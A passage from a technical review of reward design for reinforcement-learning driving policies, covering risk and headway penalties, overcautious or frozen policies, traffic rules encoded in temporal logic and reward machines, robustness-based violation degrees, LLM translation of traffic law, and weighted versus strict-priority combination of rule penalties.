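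To test the reward, Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Each action set a target speed and a position within the lane, and a conventional planner worked out the path. The policies took input from a forward camera and a laser scanner. The researchers trained them on seven junctions and tested them on three others.

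There were three versions of the reward. The simplest covered traffic rules and progress, the next added driving style and comfort, and the complete version added the risk term. All three also included the rewards and penalties for ending a drive. These were the results at the highest traffic density:

| Outcome | Rules and progress | With style and comfort | With the risk term as well |
|---|---|---|---|
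| Reached the goal | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Collided | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Ran out of time | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Average speed | 2.42 m/s | 2.91 m/s | 2.78 m/s |

Adding the risk term cut collisions from 62.7% to 38.8%, but departures from the road rose from 0.0% to 12.8%, offsetting about half of that gain. At half the traffic density, collisions fell from 35.5% to 19.6% and departures rose from 0.2% to 7.3%.

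The weights may explain why the car leaves the road more often in denser traffic. A car whose centre is on the lane marking loses only 0.06 points per step for being off-centre, but it can lose a full point for being close to another vehicle. Moving sideways away from that vehicle therefore increases the reward almost immediately. The risk field surrounds vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so the car receives no comparable penalty as it nears the edge. In denser traffic, there are more vehicles to move away from.

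Another possible explanation is that the policy leaves the road deliberately because the penalty is smaller than for crashing. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, saw this in their trials when they gave collisions a higher penalty than other violations. This explanation is unlikely here, because the penalty is 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. The departures look more like evasive moves that went too far.

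Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task, but their experiment doesn't show that it is necessary, because they did not train a version with a stronger lane term or with a risk field along the kerb. Either might have kept much of the benefit while sending fewer cars off the road.

Both collision rates are far too high for road use. Even with the risk term, almost two in five drives through dense traffic ended in a collision, at speeds of no more than 22 km/h. The figures are useful for comparing rewards under the same training, but they don't show how much the elaborate field contributes, since none of the three versions used a simple TTC or headway penalty instead.

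### Other tests of margin terms

Raising the collision penalty may not have the same effect as penalising closeness. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which a policy had to avoid a pillar rather than drive on a road. One version of the reward included a potential field, which penalises closeness to the pillar. In another version without the field, the researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each value. Neither increase reproduced the field's effect on clearance. The researchers could not rule out that a still larger penalty would work, but a collision penalty of any size leaves near misses unpenalised.

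Li, Kooij and Spaan reached a less favourable conclusion about margin terms. They trained policies to turn left across traffic and to overtake on a motorway, using an algorithm that maximises progress while keeping the accumulated safety cost below a limit. Policies trained with a safety cost based on TTC or a risk field learned faster at first but ended up worse than those trained with the simplest cost, which was 10 for any collision, for leaving the road or route, or for driving on the wrong side. They suggest that margin measures focus on particular kinds of possible collision and so discourage the policy from exploring better solutions. They give no figures for these trials, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect.

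The two driving results are compatible. Abouelazm and colleagues' baseline policy crashed in most of its drives through dense traffic, so almost any useful warning could help it, whereas a stronger learner may learn to avoid crashes from the crashes alone. In addition, Li, Kooij and Spaan measured success by progress and violations, neither of which measures how much room the car left.

### Drivers that hang back or freeze

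Margin penalties can also make a policy too cautious. Some policies hang back because extra distance always increases the reward. With an inverse-distance penalty and no threshold, for example, a car 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead can still reduce its penalty slightly by falling back to 80 metres.

Freezing usually has more to do with how training unfolds. An untrained policy steers and accelerates almost at random, so most attempts to move end in penalties, while a parked car loses little. If the policy settles on standing still before it has learned to drive, it is stuck in a local optimum, where small changes only lower its return even though much better policies exist. In their survey of motion planning, Li and colleagues describe a milder case, in which shaping and safety terms together leave a car following slow vehicles indefinitely.

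*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that lowering the permitted safety cost reduced failures but made the agent steadily more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, it did not move at all. The paper's explanation is that heavy penalties early in training had a lasting effect on what the agent learned.

Jaeger and colleagues found that how designers combine the terms can matter as much as the penalty itself. They added points for safe TTC, legal speed and comfort to the points for progress, instead of using those terms to reduce the progress reward. With this additive reward, a stationary car scores full marks on everything except progress, and the policy performed worse in preliminary trials in CARLA. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, the additive version scored 93.1 out of 100, against 90.6 for the original, in traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle.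 Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy cannot avoid driving. The additive version also had twice as much training, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

A timid driving policy can score worse in hard scenarios but collide at lower speeds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a policy that learned from a self-play teacher with one that imitated human driving. In the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the self-play policy gave way, often got stuck, and scored 21.6, against 32.5 for the imitation policy. But over the whole test, its collisions averaged 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy. The researchers do not attribute its caution to a margin term, but designers who tune such a term face the same trade-off between getting stuck and colliding at higher speeds.

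One remedy for excessive caution is to cap the penalty, so that a single close encounter cannot outweigh a whole drive's progress. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses a bounded term with a required distance of 5 metres, but still gives it two thirds of the weight among the terms that apply during a drive. Abouelazm and colleagues scale both risk and progress to a maximum of 1 and weight them equally. They warn that a policy may learn to stay still if progress has the lowest weight. If the cap is too low, however, the policy can gain more reward by squeezing through a narrow gap than it loses to the penalty.

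Designers can also penalise gaps that are too long. For example, they might set no penalty for a headway between 2 and 3 seconds, and a penalty that increases the further the headway falls outside that range. The upper limit should apply only when the ego vehicle could safely and legally close the gap. Otherwise the reward term would penalise the policy for letting a speeding leader pull away or for slowing early for a red light.

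Waiting needs different treatment, because a car at a busy junction may have good reason to stand still. If the reward deducts points for every second of delay as well as for closeness, the car loses points whether it waits or goes, and over a long wait the deductions can exceed the penalty for a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore give no penalty when a drive runs out of time, although their speed term still lowers the reward for each step spent waiting. In dense traffic, none of the drives with the risk term ran out of time, so the term did not make this policy freeze. Jaeger and colleagues end a drive when the car has not exceeded 0.1 m/s for 90 seconds. They deduct nothing, but the car can't earn the rest of its progress reward.

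Finally, designers can enforce the minimum gap outside the reward. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) limit the speeds and positions that an automated motorway driver may choose, so that it can always stop behind the car ahead if both brake equally hard. Their reward still penalizes following too closely, but because the minimum gap is enforced separately, the penalty only has to reflect how much extra room the designers want.

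## Writing traffic rules as penalties

A program can penalise a short gap using only positions and speeds. To penalise a broken traffic rule, it also needs information about which rule applies, what it requires and, often, what the car did earlier. Statutes rarely state rules and their conditions in a form that a program can use.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules in four steps:

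1. They collected the sources that bear on a rule: the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. They restated the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers could check it.
3. They broke the sentence into predicates, which are true-or-false statements that a program can evaluate, such as "the car is standing still".
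4. They joined the predicates in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, then applied the method to junctions.

### A stop sign, from law to number

The German stop sign obliges a driver to stop and give way. Its wording doesn't specify how long the car must stand or how close to the line. Maierhofer and his colleagues restate the duty to stop as follows: before entering the junction, the ego vehicle must stand in front of the stop line for a set time. They treat giving way as a separate rule. A program then has to detect five facts:

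| Predicate | Test |
|---|---|
| Stop sign applies | The car's lane has a stop sign |
| Traffic light applies | A working traffic light controls the junction |
| Line in front | The stop line is ahead and less than 1 m away |
| Passing the line | The line is in front at this time step but not at the next |
| Standing still | The speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero |

The researchers chose the 1 metre, the 0.1 m/s and a waiting time of 3 seconds themselves. Their formula is

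G( passing_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line_in_front ∧ standing_still ) ) )

G means "always", O means "at least once before", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". Under this rule, a car may pass the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light only if it has already stood still for three seconds with the line just ahead. A car that stops second in a queue and then follows the car in front across the line breaks the rule, because it was too far back when it stopped.

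The formula is either true or false for a given drive. To grade the penalty, designers need a violation degree, a number for how far the drive departs from the rule. Two candidates are the waiting time that the car missed and its lowest speed in the last metre before the line. The final column of this invented example combines them, charging up to 5 points for each:

| Behaviour | Missing waiting time | Lowest speed | Penalty |
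|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for 3 s | 0 s | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Stops for 2 s | 1 s | 0 m/s | 1.7 |
| Rolls across at 1 m/s | 3 s | 1 m/s | 5.6 |
| Drives across at 8 m/s | 3 s | 8 m/s | 10 |

Neither waiting time nor lowest speed is enough by itself. Waiting time is zero whether the car rolls through or drives straight through, so a policy that has not yet learned to stop would gain nothing by slowing down. Lowest speed reaches zero even if the car stops only for a moment, so it can't show whether the stop was a full one.

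The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the reward lost by waiting. If other reward terms subtract 2 points for each second of delay, waiting the full three seconds loses 6 points, while stopping for an instant loses only the 5-point penalty. The policy will then learn at best to stop for an instant and drive on. Designers can prevent this by raising the penalty for missing time or by adding a fixed penalty for any incomplete stop.

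### Remembering the stop

Suppose two cars cross a stop line at 2 m/s. One has just waited for three seconds and is pulling away, while the other has rolled up without stopping. At that moment, their positions, speeds and surroundings can be identical. A reward function that depends only on the present state and action must give both cars the same reward, so it will penalise both or neither, even though only one broke the rule.

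*Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a stop-sign term without memory. It depends on the car's speed v and its distance d from the sign, and it compares them with ideal values v* and d*:

φ = exp( −[(v − v*)² + (d − d*)²] / 2σ² ) − 1

The term reaches its maximum of 0 when the car has the ideal speed at the ideal distance, and approaches −1 far from that point. If the ideal speed is zero, the car learns to stop in the right place. But its reward drops as soon as it moves off, so if this is the only reward, the car does best to stay at the sign. The term may suit an exercise that ends at the sign, but not a longer drive.

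A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a small state machine that runs alongside the simulator, changes state when certain events occur, and issues a reward with each change. A machine for the stop sign needs only two states:

| Present state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet stopped | The car completes 3 s at a standstill in front of the line | Has stopped | 0 |
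| Not yet stopped | The car crosses the line | Not yet stopped | −10 |
| Has stopped | The car crosses the line | Not yet stopped | 0 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines to build traffic rules into the reward for automated motorway driving. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define a reward machine by four components: a finite set of states, a starting state, a function that gives the next state and a function that gives the reward. The machine can issue a fixed penalty, which is simpler, or a graded one.

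In the stop-sign formula, O covers all of the recording up to the present, so a stop at one junction would also satisfy the rule at every later one. Maierhofer and his colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each scene contains a single junction. A designer who trains on longer routes has to reset the memory to "not yet stopped" after each crossing.

An ordinary reward machine has no clock to time the three-second wait. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks, so that a change of state can depend on how much time has passed. Gómez Ruiz and her colleagues instead use a temporal-logic formula, which can cover the last few seconds of driving, as the event. In a simulator with ten steps a second, a designer could also count the wait with a chain of 30 states.

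The policy also needs the machine's state as an input. Without it, the policy's input at the line is the same before and after the wait, so the car may drive off too soon or keep waiting. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore add the state to the observation. They tested the approach on a puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, agents trained with the machine averaged 0.98 over five training runs, and ordinary agents averaged 0.20 over five. The machine changed the reward as well as the observation, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of observing the state.

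Designers must also decide when to apply the penalty. In the motivating example of *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a car earns 1 point if it reaches its destination having obeyed the right-of-way rules throughout, and 0 otherwise. After one violation, further violations don't change the car's reward. Penalizing each violation at the stop line where it happens gives the car a reason to obey the rules for the rest of the drive.

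### Yes-or-no and graded penalties

Speeding is the clearest example of what designers gain and lose by scaling a penalty with the severity of the violation. Suppose a car earns 0.02 points per step for each km/h of speed. The table gives its net gain per step from exceeding the limit under three invented penalties: a fixed 0.5 points, 0.03 points per km/h of excess, and 0.001 points times the square of the excess.

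| Excess speed | Fixed | Proportional | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/h | −0.48 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 10 km/h | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20 km/h | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 40 km/h | +0.30 | −0.40 | −0.80 |

A fixed penalty for speeding, like one for a short gap, doesn't grow with the violation. A car that can exceed the limit by more than 25 km/h therefore gets more total reward for doing so than for obeying the limit, and that reward keeps rising with speed.

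In this example, the proportional penalty always outweighs the reward for speed, but at 1 km/h over the limit the difference is only 0.01 points, which a small improvement in another term could cancel. With the squared penalty, slight speeding increases the total reward even without such an improvement, because the penalty initially grows more slowly than the reward for speed. The best speed is therefore always somewhat above the limit, and in this example it is 10 km/h over.

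Designers can combine a fixed penalty with a proportional one. In the example, the combination makes any speeding a clear loss, which grows as the car goes faster. None of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed enforces speed limits strictly; all the speeding penalties they found depend on how far the car exceeds the limit. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) defend grading compliance by degree because a yes-or-no measure makes no allowance for reasonable deviations, such as speeding briefly to avoid an obstacle.

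Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, divide violations into bands. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as practically the same, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as much worse. They developed the bands for a motion planner, but the bands would also work in a reward. Any violation would then bring a noticeable penalty, and large violations a larger one. However, slowing down slightly within a band would not reduce the penalty.

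### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) provides a general way to calculate a violation degree from a formula. It assigns each formula a number called robustness, which is positive when the drive satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For "speed is below 50", robustness is 50 minus the speed.
- For "not A", it is the robustness of A with the sign reversed.
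- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values.
- For "A or B", it is the larger.
- For "always A", it is the smallest value of A over the period.
- For "eventually A" or "once A", it is the largest.

Take a car in a 50 km/h zone, with one speed reading per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 46 | 49 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| 50 − speed | 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 2 |

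The robustness of "always below 50" is the smallest number in the bottom row, −4, because the car exceeded the limit by 4 km/h at its worst moment. Halder and colleagues turn robustness ρ into a cost:

c = −min(0, ρ)

The cost here is 4. For a car that never exceeded 49 km/h, the robustness would be at least 1 and the cost 0. The min(0, ρ) also matters in a reward, because a policy rewarded with the robustness itself would get 19 more points per reading at 30 km/h than at 49 km/h, although both speeds are within the limit.

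Robustness over a whole drive depends on the worst moment, not on how long the violation lasts. A car that drives at 46 km/h and then at 54 for the remaining five readings also scores −4. Halder and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with two cars passing a broken-down vehicle. Both stray equally far over the lane boundary, but only one returns to its lane, and standard robustness gives them the same score. Their measure combines the size of a violation with its duration, using a weight to set the balance between the two.

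Reinforcement learning allows a simpler remedy because the return is already a sum over time. If the reward function penalizes each reading's excess separately, the first car loses 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 points and the second loses 5 × 4 = 20. Penalties at each step also show the training algorithm when the violation occurred. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that the robustness of a formula covering a whole drive is not very informative until the drive is over, so they prefer to base rewards on formulas that cover a few steps.

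Formulas that mix units need more care. The stop-sign rule joins a distance condition and a speed condition with "and", which takes the smaller of the two margins. Half a metre is 0.5 in metres but 50 in centimetres, so the choice of unit can decide which margin is smaller. Designers can avoid this by first dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity.

### Other rules in the same form

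The posted speed limit is the easiest rule to encode, but the German motorway rule has other requirements. Maierhofer and colleagues also require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see, to respect the limit for its type of vehicle, and to drive slowly enough that it doesn't have to brake abruptly for a lower limit ahead. Another of their rules forbids driving so slowly that the car impedes traffic, which counteracts any incentive to stay far below the limit.

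Maierhofer and colleagues forbid crossing at a red light. They also forbid crossing on yellow if the car can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 50 km/h, a car stops in about 24 metres, so a car 30 metres from the junction should stop when the light turns yellow, while one 20 metres away may continue.

As printed, their formula has a loophole. It forbids crossing on yellow only if the car has remained able to stop ever since the light changed. If the car 30 metres away keeps going, in less than half a second it is too close to stop, and the rule no longer applies. A policy that is rewarded for progress could learn to exploit this. Designers can close the loophole by recording whether the car could stop when the light changed, and using that record until the light changes again.

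Traffic-light violations also vary in severity. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly because they stopped slightly too late. A yes-or-no penalty treats a car that stops just past the line the same as one that drives through the junction, while a penalty that grows with the distance past the line is larger for the car that drives through.

Rules about solid lines depend on facts that their text leaves out. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, work through a German rule that forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. To apply it, a program has to check that both vehicles are in the same lane, that the neighbouring lane carries oncoming traffic and that the line between the lanes is solid and white. The rule still allows a car to pass a cyclist if there is room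 within its own lane. The violation degree can be the distance the car extends over the line. A driver stuck behind a broken-down lorry may have to cross the line, so designers also need to rank the rules by priority.

Some rules require action well in advance. Huang and colleagues formalise the no-overtaking sign as a duty to be in the rightmost lane when passing it. A car alongside a long lorry may have no room to move back by the time the sign is close. If a violation becomes unavoidable more than two seconds before it happens, a planner that looks two seconds ahead cannot prevent it. Huang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict future violations, using the robustness of three motorway rules as its reward. The planner uses the predictions as a cost. The network receives the distance to the next sign once the car is within 100 metres of it, which gives a car at 25 m/s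 four seconds to react.

Right of way requires comparing vehicles. Maierhofer and his colleagues give each approach to a junction a priority value that depends on its signs and, in some cases, on the direction of the turn. The value is 4 or 5 for a priority road, 3 for a road without signs, 2 for a give-way sign and 1 for a stop sign. If two vehicles have equal priority, the one coming from the right goes first. A vehicle without priority may still enter the junction if it doesn't endanger the other.

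The last rule is the required following gap, which the motorway formalisation bases on stopping distances, much as RSS does. The researchers assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the minimum gap is

25² / (2 × 10) − 25² / (2 × 10.5) + 25 × 0.3 = 9 metres

That is a headway of 0.36 seconds, so a car following at 20 metres complies, although German drivers learn to keep 45 metres. The values may be accurate for an automated car that reacts quickly and brakes hard, but a penalty based on them will not stop a policy from tailgating. Preventing that requires a separate headway term or more cautious values. The rule requires a larger gap when the ego vehicle is faster than its leader. For example, a car travelling at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s must keep 42 metres. About 63% of the recorded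 vehicles complied.

When another car cuts in, the formula suspends the distance requirement for three seconds to give the ego vehicle time to restore the gap. A car that pulls in 15 metres ahead and travels 5 m/s faster than the ego vehicle will be 30 metres ahead when the three seconds end. The reward function again needs memory, in this case to store when the cut-in began.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a similar allowance in a simulated motorway driver. Their reward machine has a tailgating event that occurs only if the car has been too close for ten steps. Unlike the German rule, this event does not depend on who caused the short gap, so the ego vehicle can also briefly move too close without triggering it.

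### Vague words, exceptions and uncertain facts

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues say one reason is that courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so engineers can hold it to more precise rules, though someone has to choose the numbers in those rules.

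In the junction rules, "not endangering" another vehicle becomes three tests. The ego vehicle must not be in the area where the two paths cross if the other vehicle will arrive there within 1 second. It must also wait until half a second after the other vehicle has left. Finally, it must not cause the other vehicle to brake. The program assumes this has happened if the other vehicle decelerates at 1 m/s² or more while the ego vehicle is less than 15 metres ahead of it. This test doesn't establish why the other vehicle braked, so the program may wrongly count a violation if the other driver brakes to look for a parking space.

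The motorway rules define "congestion" as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h, and a "slightly higher speed" as less than 20 km/h faster. A car impedes traffic only if it is at least 54 km/h below the speed it could reasonably drive. On a clear road with a limit of 120 km/h, a car driving at 70 km/h would therefore comply, although many drivers behind it would say it was impeding them. A word such as "reasonable" has no correct numerical value, so a designer who picks one is deciding how the car should treat other people.

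Leaving out an exception can change behaviour as much as choosing a poor threshold. German motorway law normally forbids passing faster on the right, but allows it at a slightly higher speed when traffic on the left is queuing. Without that exception, a car with an empty lane ahead would have to stop beside a stationary queue. Huang and colleagues keep the exception for queues but omit others, because their recordings contain no ramps or broad lane markings. That is reasonable for their experiment, but the reward would need those exceptions on other roads. Abouelazm and colleagues found no rule relaxations in the rewards they reviewed.

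Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that traffic rules can also vary between cities in one country, and that amendments take effect on particular dates. A designer can include the local speed limit in the policy's observation so that one policy works under many limits. A new kind of rule is harder to accommodate, because the policy has learned from the old penalties and will usually need further training.

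Even a correct formula gives the wrong penalty if its inputs are wrong. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, warn that subtle changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a simulator, the reward function can use the true sign even when the policy's camera misreads it, so the penalty is correct, but the policy can't connect it with anything it observed. When designers compute rewards from real recordings, a missed sign produces no penalty, and the policy learns that driving through was acceptable.

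Measurement error can also affect whether a car counts as stationary. The junction rules treat a car as stationary below 0.1 m/s, while the motorway rules use 0.01 m/s. If the speed sensor is wrong by 0.05 m/s, a parked car would count as stationary under the junction rules but not under the motorway rules. The junction rules also assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, so a reward based on them would need further terms for ordinary city streets.

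### Deriving rules automatically

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers are using language models to do part of the work. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy.

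Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. The model had to translate each rule into Prolog, a logic programming language. The prompt guided it through four stages: identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, map the rule to logic and write the code. The second stage was meant to make explicit the facts that the legal text assumes but leaves unstated.

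With this prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. It translated 12 correctly when given 19 worked examples instead, and 11 when the rules and examples were in a simplified, more regular form of English. The four stages therefore gained only three rules, and all 20 rules concern the same road marking. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do. Zin and colleagues let the model create new predicates when none of the 60 supplied ones fit, but a reward function can't use a new predicate until an engineer has written a program to detect it.

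Jian and colleagues instead study how to work out which laws apply in a scene and what they require. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, using a classification of roads, signs, weather and other features. Their program retrieves a provision only if the scene meets all of its conditions. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then lists what the car must and must not do.

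The table compares the results with the best alternative that used the same language model. F1 combines how much of the output is correct with how much of the correct answer the output includes. Its maximum is 1.

| Task | Best alternative | Jian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match laws to traffic conditions | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Derive what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 |
| Derive what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 |

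These are large improvements, but the last two scores measure how many words the output shares with human-written requirements. A requirement can share nearly all its words with the correct one and still have the wrong speed or leave out a "not", so these scores do not show how many requirements a designer could safely turn into penalties.

A mistranslated rule does more harm in a reward than in a report that someone reads, because training makes the policy better at following the wrong rule. Designers can draft the translation with a language model, but a lawyer should still check the plain-language version and an engineer should test the formula on drives with known violations. Maierhofer and his colleagues checked their junction rules both ways, with lawyers' feedback and hand-made test scenes.

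The derived requirements are already useful for detecting violations. Jian and colleagues installed a monitor based on them in 20 automated driving systems during a Chinese competition, with simulated traffic added to real roads. The monitor detected that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and that more than half failed to give way properly. Experts confirmed the results.

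## Combining the terms when rules conflict

Even when a reward contains a sensible penalty for every rule, the car can face situations where it has to break one. If a lorry breaks down in a lane beside a solid line, the car behind must either cross the line or wait until the lorry moves. Passing a cyclist creates a similar conflict. If the cyclist takes up the first metre of road from the kerb, a two-metre-wide car that leaves the 1.5-metre gap in the Highway Code reaches 4.5 metres from the kerb. In a lane 3.25 metres wide, that puts it 1.25 metres over the line.

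When a car merges, keeping a safe following gap can conflict with making progress. The RSS assumptions that gave a gap of 78 metres at 25 m/s give about 23 metres at 10 m/s. Drivers who keep a headway of 1.5 seconds leave only 15 metres between cars at that speed, so a car that never accepts less than 23 metres can't join them. Emergency vehicles can make two legal duties conflict, for example when a car at a red light has to roll over the stop line to let an ambulance through. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a similar choice, in which a car can cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass or keep its lane until the line becomes dashed.

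Which rule gives way depends on how the designers combine the terms.

### Adding up the penalties

Halder and colleagues apply three rules to the blocked lane: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. They grade each violation in whole numbers, with 0 or 1 for a collision, 0 to 6 for lost progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. The first five rows of the table use their grades. The last row adds an invented case in which a car scrapes past the lorry without slowing down or leaving its lane. Each of the three columns on the right adds up the grades using a different set of weights for the three rules, and the lowest total is best.

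| Manoeuvre | Collision | Lost progress | Lane | Plain sum | Weights 16, 4, 1 | Weights 32, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Passes but stays over the line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Passes slightly faster, with a larger lane violation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Waits behind the lorry | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Hits the lorry | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 32 | 48 |
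| Scrapes past the lorry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 32 |

With a plain sum, designers choose the terms but set no weights. In this example the car scrapes past the lorry, and hitting it squarely would add no more to the penalty than waiting. The scales of the terms act as hidden weights, because a collision can add only 1 penalty point while lost progress can add 6.

Designers usually respond to such conflicts by making the collision penalty very large. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a recent example, adds four terms for fast driving, which cover car-following, traffic rules, speed and collisions. Its designers tuned the values by trial and chose a collision penalty meant to dominate the other terms.

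Whether a penalty dominates depends on how much the other terms can accumulate. In Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward, for example, a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for being below the desired speed, and a car that collides at very low speed loses about 25 points. Without discounting or the other terms, a car that waits for 200 steps loses about as many points as one that crashes at that speed.

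### How large a weight has to be

With weights of 16, 4 and 1, the car passes the lorry and returns to its lane, as most people would want. But if oncoming traffic prevents it from leaving its lane, the penalty is 16 points for scraping past the lorry and 20 for waiting, so the car scrapes past. Each weight is only four times the one below it, so five grades of lost progress outweigh one grade of collision.

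Raising the collision weight to 32 solves the problem. The lower two rules add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27 points, so a collision always scores worse than any combination of waiting and lane violations. In general, weights reproduce a priority order only if one grade of violation of a rule adds more points than the worst possible total from all the rules below it.

In reinforcement learning, that total also grows with time. The 2025 reward gives progress and risk a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. A full violation of the driving-style term for five steps subtracts 1.25 points, more than the 1 point subtracted for a full risk violation in one step. With a discount factor γ, a violation that lasts indefinitely subtracts as much as 1/(1 − γ) immediate steps, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. For a single step of violation at one level to always outweigh any violation at the level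 below, the weights would have to fall by a factor of more than 100 per level, instead of four. With four levels, the top weight would be over a million times the bottom one, and small errors in estimating the top term would outweigh the comfort term.

A factor of four is still a reasonable choice for designers who want to allow trade-offs. Most people would accept a very slight increase in risk for one step to avoid driving off-centre for a minute. The weights represent that kind of preference, but they do not guarantee that one term always takes priority over another, even if the designers ranked the terms first.

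A weighted sum can't select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a car can wait (5 grades of lost progress, none of lane violation), edge partly over the line (3 and 2) or cross fully (0 and 3). Edging over beats waiting only if the lane weight is smaller than the progress weight. It beats crossing fully only if the lane weight is more than three times the progress weight. No pair of weights meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects edging over. Reward conditioning, which trains one policy under many weights, doesn't remove this limit.

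### Strict priority

With a strict priority order, designers rank the rules instead of weighting them. As in alphabetical order, the program compares two manoeuvres on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions comes first, progress second and lane-keeping third, the car passes a lorry blocking its lane and then returns to the lane, or waits if oncoming traffic prevents it from passing.

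It is hard to find one order that suits every situation. If lane-keeping ranks above progress, the car waits behind the lorry indefinitely. If progress ranks higher, the car passes the lorry but will also cross a solid line to overtake a slow tractor whenever that gains one grade of progress. Halder and colleagues use both orders. Progress outranks lane-keeping in their lorry example, but in the 12-rule list for their larger tests, lane-keeping ranks sixth and keeping to schedule last, which, taken literally, would leave the car behind the lorry.

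Strict priority also gives tiny differences too much influence. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one plan has costs of 3.005 and 100 on two rules, and another has costs of 3.006 and 2. The first plan wins by 0.001 on the first rule, although it does far worse on the second. Grading violations in bands prevents this, except when a tiny difference crosses the edge of a band. In the lorry example, the third manoeuvre makes slightly more progress than the second, but both fall in the same progress band, so the smaller lane violation decides.

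A fixed tolerance has no such edges, but it can rank options inconsistently. If the program treats clearances within 20 centimetres of each other as equal, 1.0 metres ties with 1.15, and 1.15 ties with 1.3, yet 1.3 ranks above 1.0. The program's choice can then depend on which options it compares.

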